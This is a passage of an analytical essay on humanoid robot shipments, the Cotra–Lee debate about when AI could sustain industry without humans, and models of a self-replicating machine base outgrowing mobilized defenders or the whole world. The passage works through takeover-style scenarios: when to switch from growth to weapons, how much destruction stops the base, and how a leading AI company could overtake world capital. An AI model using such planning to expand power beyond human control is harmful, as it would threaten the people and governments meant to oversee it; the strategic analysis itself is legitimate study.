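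Denain and Rivière assume human managers and workers throughout and mostly set aside robots that build robots, which they expect to matter only after the first few waves of production. Their staffing figures help explain why. If 120,000 people can run plants that make 10 million robots a year, each worker accounts for more than 80 robots a year, and replacing those workers would do little to raise output. To raise it much, robots would have to speed up reducer production and plant construction. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) makes a related distinction in its model between the point at which robots begin to increase their own production and the point at which that production is comparable with conventional manufacturing. A forecast that treats the two as one event will predict that robots take over robot production too early.

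### Shipments in 2026

Humanoid production has so far followed the fast trend that Denain and Rivière called anomalous. According to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, Chinese makers shipped 14,400 humanoids in 2025, about 80% of the world total. That puts the total at about 18,000, close to Denain and Rivière's 16,000.

Counts of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 vary widely. The market research firm IDC counted almost 25,000, up 432 per cent on a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 and Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. The three research firms' growth figures imply doubling times of five to six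 months.

Commercial forecasters expect growth in humanoid robot shipments to slow. Smart Analytics Global predicts about 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030 (An ninh Thủ đô, *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*), a doubling time of 16 months. Bank of America expects 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030 (Fortune, 2026), a doubling time of 13 months. Both forecasts are below the 1.5 million that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable after a demand shock. Bank of America also expects the cost of parts for a Chinese humanoid to fall from $35,000 in 2025 to less than $17,000 in 2030. That is a fall of about 11 per cent per doubling of yearly shipments, roughly half the rate that Todd assumed.

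More than 70 per cent of shipments now go to industrial and commercial customers, compared with about half the year before, but relatively few of the robots do economically valuable work. In late July 2026 the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoid and four-legged robots and their parts, citing national security.

### A slower view

The forecasts above mostly start from the moment when robots become capable, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that this moment is near. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk, he and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, debate when AI could keep expanding its own factories, mines and power plants if every human died. This is close to a self-replicating industrial base. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, with less than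 a 10 per cent chance in the next 20.

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from the first robot with human physical abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired ones. He points to Starship's delivery robots, which he saw working well on a university campus six years ago and which are still not common, and to Waymo, whose self-driving cars now work but will need years to expand. A humanoid that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out would not pay for itself, even if it could do the work.

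Cotra replied that companies already make thousands of humanoid robots, which are not very useful mainly because their software is poor. She argued that if AI improves enough to control them, production will already be under way. She also asked whether one should simply extrapolate the trend once robots as capable as humans were in production and output was doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth becomes predictable at that point, but thought progress on repairs would remain hard to predict.

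Cotra and Lee disagree less about the speed of production than it seems. Makers are shipping about 50,000 humanoids a year, according to IDC. If that doubled every year, the total made would reach 100 million in about ten years and a billion in a little over 13, both within Lee's range of 10 to 20 years. They differ mainly over when to start counting, because Lee does not think today's robots are the machines in question. They also disagree about how many robots and people an independent machine economy would need. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots and a few thousand people would be enough. Lee thinks it would take far more people, because robots can do only 99 per cent of some jobs in mines, on telephone poles and in crawl spaces all over the world.

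The wartime analogy cannot settle when the count should start. American factories in 1942 mostly made weapons that engineers had designed before the war, and the question was how many they could make. Lee says that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he is wrong. The 2026 shipments are some evidence of that kind, but he would also watch cost and repairability. Shipment counts also do not show how long the robots keep working.

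## Whether mobilizing defenders could keep pace with self-replicating industry

Suppose one country already has a small industrial base that copies itself without human workers, and its rivals see the danger and mobilize as the United States did in the 1940s. Weapons output in a mobilized economy rises quickly and levels off after about three years. The self-copying base starts with low output that doubles repeatedly, and if the doubling continues, its output must eventually pass any fixed ceiling. The defenders need to know how long that will take and what they can do in the meantime.

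### When the machine base matches the defenders' output

A simple model with round numbers can illustrate the race, though it is not a forecast. The defenders' economy has a constant yearly output of 1. They put 9 per cent of it into weapons in the first year, 30 per cent in the second and 40 per cent from the third year on, as the United States did from 1941 to 1943. The machine base starts at the same time with a yearly output of m and doubles every T months, because its owner reinvests everything. A dollar of output buys equally good weapons on both sides, and neither side attacks factories.

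After n doublings the base makes m × 2^n a year. It matches the defenders' ceiling when this equals 0.4, so

n = log₂(0.4/m)

If the self-replicating base starts at 1 per cent of the defenders' economy, it reaches 40 per cent after log₂ 40, or about 5.3, doublings. To do so within the three years that mobilization takes, it must double in less than 36/5.3 = 6.8 months.

The next table repeats the calculation for other starting sizes and adds the number of years until a match at three growth speeds. Binder calculates a doubling time of fourteen months for present American production methods, including construction delays, and six months is the middle of his range for an economy that chose new methods. In the last column, the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 0.79 times as long as the one before, which is Davidson and Hadshar's middle assumption about learning.

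| Starting size (% of defenders' economy) | Doublings needed | Slowest doubling time that matches in 3 years | Years to match, doubling every 14 months | Years to match, doubling every 6 months | Years to match, first doubling 1 year, then faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 18 months | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 6.8 months | 6.2 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 0.1 | 8.6 | 4.2 months | 10.1 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

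Times under three years are slightly too long, because the defenders would still be below their ceiling.

With present methods, defenders who mobilize at once can outproduce a base that starts at 1 per cent of the economy for about six years. If the base doubles every six months, they lose their lead before the end of the third year. Starting size matters as much as speed. One per cent of an economy the size of America's is about what the five largest American technology firms spent on capital in 2025, far beyond the scale of a laboratory project.

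The 40 per cent ceiling may be too generous to the defenders. According to Bossie and Mason, contracts for goods and services averaged only 23 per cent of American output during the war. At 23 per cent, the self-replicating base needs 4.5 doublings to match the defenders, which it achieves within three years if it doubles in under 8 months.

### Investment from the owner's ordinary economy

A machine base would not have to grow from its own output alone, since its owner could also invest in it from the ordinary economy, as in Binder's simple model of the transition. If that economy is as large as the defenders' and invests a share s of its output each year, then after t years a base that began with nothing makes

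s × (e^(gt) − 1)

where g is the base's own growth rate. With s = 0.13, Binder's rough upper limit, and g = 0.59, output reaches 0.4 after 2.4 years. With s = 0.01 it takes 6.3 years. A large country that invests heavily can therefore make up for starting small, and it could also convert its ordinary factories to weapons as the defenders do.

The estimate that energy output doubles in 2.4 years is probably too short, because an ordinary economy makes few of the capital goods that the base needs. In the more detailed model of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, an average construction lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years raises the doubling time to about 4 years, with plants running around the clock. The supply of robots does not limit growth, since it passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches the hundreds of millions by the eighth.

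Heavy saving speeds growth by a limited amount. Without construction lags, energy output doubles in 2.6 years if a country invests half of its output and in 3.8 years if it invests 30 per cent. Even in an arms race, a country that already saves half of its output gains only about two months by saving more.

### Late warning and existing weapons

The defenders may take time to notice the base or to agree on what to do. If they start a year late, they reach their ceiling at the end of the fourth year, and a base that starts at 1 per cent can match them by then with a doubling time of 9 months. If they start two years late, a doubling time of 11 months is enough.

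A late start is more dangerous the faster the base grows. If the defenders start two years late and the base doubles every year, its output averages about 6 per cent of their economy in their first year of mobilization, less than the 9 per cent they put into weapons. If it doubles every six months, its output averages 35 per cent, nearly four times what they put into weapons. Defenders who count only weapons may also get poor warning, since a base that is still growing mostly makes machinery, metals and buildings.

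Existing weapons favour the defenders. At the end of the third year they have made weapons worth 9 + 30 + 40 = 79 per cent of a year's national output, while a base that reinvested everything has made none. If its owner wants the largest possible arsenal at time t and switches the whole base to weapons at time u, the arsenal will be

m × e^(gu) × (t − u)

This is largest when t − u = 1/g, so a base that doubles every year should switch about 17 months before the chosen date. On this plan, a base that starts at 1 per cent must double about every 4 months, instead of every 7, to match the defenders' arsenal after three years. If it doubles every year, it matches their yearly output after 5.3 years but their arsenal only after 9.3.

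Weapons from before the crisis add little to this protection. If the defenders already own weapons worth another 30 per cent of a year's output, equal to ten years of purchases at 3 per cent of output, the base needs 9.4 years to match their arsenal instead of 9.3. By then it is growing so fast that it can produce the equivalent of the extra stock in weeks.

The calculation leaves out weapons lost during the war. Todd Harrison (2026) argues in *What It Takes to Mobilize for War* that a long war depends on who can mobilize faster, replace losses more quickly and scale up production, as well as on who starts stronger. He lists economic strength, workforce, industrial capacity and political will as the foundations of mobilization, and any of them can be the bottleneck. A machine base largely removes the need for workers, whose shortage was the American economy's tightest limit in 1944. Defenders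 with a large arsenal benefit most from it early in a war, before the machine base can replace its owner's losses faster than they can replace their own.

### Weapons now or more factories

Reinvesting everything and switching production late fits the turnpike theorem, a general result in growth theory. Binder explains in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* that a planner with a long enough horizon should first expand the industries that make the whole economy grow fastest, whatever the final product, and switch to making it only near the end.

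Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* gives an example of how much production a country loses by diverting output from reinvestment early. Two countries start with automated economies of the same size that could grow at a continuous rate of 0.80 a year. One reinvests everything and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second.

If the second country spends the other half of its output on weapons, after two years its arsenal is worth about one and a half times its starting yearly output. The first country has no weapons, but it can make 5.0 units a year against the second's 2.2. If both then make only weapons, the first catches up in about seven months. The second country's best chance is therefore to attack before then, and an owner who expects an attack cannot reinvest everything. Putting half of the base's output into weapons from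 the start halves its growth rate, so a base that starts at 1 per cent would need an underlying doubling time of 3.4 months to match the defenders in three years.

Switching from growth to weapons production would also take time. An industrial base built for fast growth is mostly steelworks, machine shops, power stations and building equipment, and its factories would need new tooling to make weapons, as American car plants did in 1942. Robots that can do many kinds of work might shorten the switch, but nobody has tested by how much.

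### Attacks and other changes

Attacks on the machine base reduce its growth by the rate at which they destroy capital. If the base doubles every year, the defenders must destroy half of its capital each year to stop it growing. If it doubles every six months, they must destroy three-quarters. Bombers exceeded that rate against German synthetic oil plants in 1944 but fell short of it against the dispersed fighter industry, so the defenders' success would depend heavily on how easily the owner could scatter the base.

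An attack that destroys half the base sets its owner back one doubling time, whatever the size of the base. When the base is 1 per cent of the size of the defenders' economy, they need to destroy plants with a yearly output of 0.5 per cent of that economy. Five doublings later, they need to destroy 32 times as much for the same delay. Early attacks are therefore much more effective, though the defenders would have to start a war over factories that might look harmless. Cutting off chips or other parts that the base cannot make might cause the same delay with less force. The owner can also strike back, but the model's fixed ceiling assumes that the defenders' factories are as safe as American ones were.

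Multiplying the defenders' output or dividing the base by a fixed factor shifts the date of the match by a fixed number of doublings. The table shows the shift for several such changes.

| Change | Doublings added | Delay if the base doubles yearly | Delay if it doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders put 60 per cent into weapons instead of 40 | 0.6 | 7 months | 3.5 months |
| An ally with an equal economy mobilizes too | 1.0 | 12 months | 6 months |
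| An attack destroys half the machine base | 1.0 | 12 months | 6 months |
| Defenders' output rises tenfold | 3.3 | 40 months | 20 months |
| Defenders lose 15 per cent of their economy | −0.2 | 3 months sooner | 1.4 months sooner |

The 60 per cent and the loss of 15 per cent are roughly the Soviet figures from the war. The tenfold rise is Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of what AI could achieve by directing human workers, before robots replace them. They think this could spread quite quickly because it needs no new machines, only phones or other sensors that let AI systems watch and advise workers, although regulation and the pace at which people adapt could slow it. Even a tenfold rise, which is doubtful, would delay the point at which a self-replicating base matches the defenders by only a little over three years if that base doubles yearly.

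### Defenders who automate too

Defenders who have the same technology can change the pattern by building their own self-replicating machine base. If they put 40 per cent of their output into weapons and another 10 per cent into this base, the formula for investment from an ordinary economy, with g = 0.59, gives a base that makes 49 per cent of a prewar year's output after three years. That is more than the 40 per cent their converted factories put into weapons. The calculation is optimistic because weapons plants and robot factories would compete for the same machine tools, and because the combined 50 per cent would approach the share of output that the Soviet Union could not sustain.

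If both sides automate, the outcome depends on who started first. Binder argues that an automated economy would outproduce any rival without one in every kind of weapon, from artillery shells to drones, and that it could arm a small country more heavily than a much more populous one. His claim that a two-year head start means four times the production is one case of a general rule. If both sides grow at the same steady rate, a head start of L months gives the leader an advantage of

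2^(L/T)

For L = 24 months, this is 16 with a doubling time T of 6 months, 4 with 12 months, 3.3 with 14 months, and 2.3 with 20 months.

The fourfold advantage takes years to appear if both countries begin with ordinary economies. The next table compares two countries of equal size. Each puts 13 per cent of its original output into a machine base that doubles every year, but one starts two years earlier. Total output includes the ordinary economy, which stays constant at 1.

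| Years since the leader began | Leader's total output | Follower's total output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 34 | 9.2 | 3.7 |

When the follower starts, the leader has only 40 per cent more output, and much of that is machinery. The two-year lead is therefore least useful in the first years, when the follower could still win a war fought with weapons from converted factories. The follower also benefits if it can copy what the leader has learned.

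The country trying to catch up industrially might not be the one that is behind in AI. In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian countries could lose the race to AGI but still come to dominate industry. Binder similarly writes that if the United States gave up the technology and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both gave it up, they would have to stop every other country from acquiring the robots and AI systems.

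It is also unclear how much military advantage a production lead gives. Davidson and MacAskill consider why twice a rival's GDP could mean a technological lead of 30 years, enough for military dominance. Countries have recently taken about 30 years to double their output, and weapons change a great deal in that time. But Binder's economy doubles by making more of the same machines, without any new technology, so twice the output in his model means twice as many weapons of the same kind. The larger economy would have better weapons only if it also did more research and kept the results to itself.

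### Outgrowing the rest of the world

If both sides grow at the same steady rate, their ratio stays constant and a lead never becomes overwhelming. Tom Davidson's 2025 essay for Forethought on whether one country could outgrow the rest argues that automated economies would not grow steadily. Output could go into making more labour, which makes more output, so the growth rate itself would rise with the size of the economy. He illustrates this with hyperbolic growth,

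Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is starting output and k is a constant. Take two countries with starting outputs of 2 and 1, and let k be 0.1 with time in years. The larger country is twice as big at the start, 2.7 times as big after two years, 6 times after four and 11 times after four and a half. The formula makes its output infinite after five years, so the pattern must break down before then, but by that point the smaller country is far behind. For one country to end up with most of the world's output in this way, Davidson estimates that output would eventually have to double every couple of years. He thinks that much faster doubling is physically possible.

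Davidson first considers an objection about trade. Countries that trade grow as one unit, so the United States, with about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow the other three-quarters if they traded with one another. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output. Davidson thinks a leader in AI might reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. (An eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, gives 73 per cent.) The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

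No country makes everything it needs, however, and chips are again the clearest case. Davidson imagines that ending trade would cut every country's output to a third for a while, which would leave a country with more than half of world output still ahead. That country might also decouple gradually, or use its strong position to negotiate trade on terms that let it outgrow the others. The weak point is the assumption that every country would lose the same proportion of its output. If a country with 60 per cent of world output fell to a third and the others only to two-thirds, its share would drop to 43 per cent, and it would start behind the others combined. Davidson replies that the loss might be brief in an economy that doubles every year or faster.

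He finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Other countries can copy technologies that the leading country had to discover, which helped Japan and China catch up in the twentieth century. A rival can take apart a robot or chip it has bought, and can train its own AI on the answers of a system the leader sells. To stop this, the leader would have to ban exports that make its companies rich.

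Most of the world's factories and workers would also be outside the leading country. If American AI companies sold their services to German manufacturers, AI systems would direct workers in Germany to build robots, which would then build the next generation there. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German firms might keep most of the profit. Davidson therefore expects a good deal of diffusion by default. He thinks the leader could outgrow other countries only with a large, coordinated effort to prevent diffusion, perhaps by a bloc extending today's export controls on AI chips or by a small group that has seized power.

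If engineers take months to dismantle the leader's machine and adapt their factories to copy it, the machine might be obsolete by the time they finish. But if the defender has AI nearly as good as the leader's, copying should speed up along with invention. Access to capable AI may therefore matter more to a defender than access to the leader's products.

Any bloc that outgrew the rest would also set a precedent. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, of whom 51 break away and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, so all of them might prefer that nobody break away in the first place. He thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country could stop part of itself from breaking away.

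A country might also make a temporary lead permanent by taking resources that nobody owns, especially in space, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. Davidson is unsure whether the country with the largest economy could take more than its proportional share of these resources.

His calculation for a single company comes closest to the catch-up model. He assumes that a company leading in AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months before others match its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. To overtake it, the company's capital must double about 8.6 times in nine months, or roughly once a month:

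$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

At a doubling time of one year, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. Davidson would bet against monthly doubling immediately after AGI. He later added that the company might start with more powerful AI, developed after a period of rapid software improvement, which would make monthly doubling more plausible. The company would still have to spend $1 trillion on factories and machines without its government intervening. Davidson notes that the government would have strong security reasons to intervene, since the same factories could make weapons.
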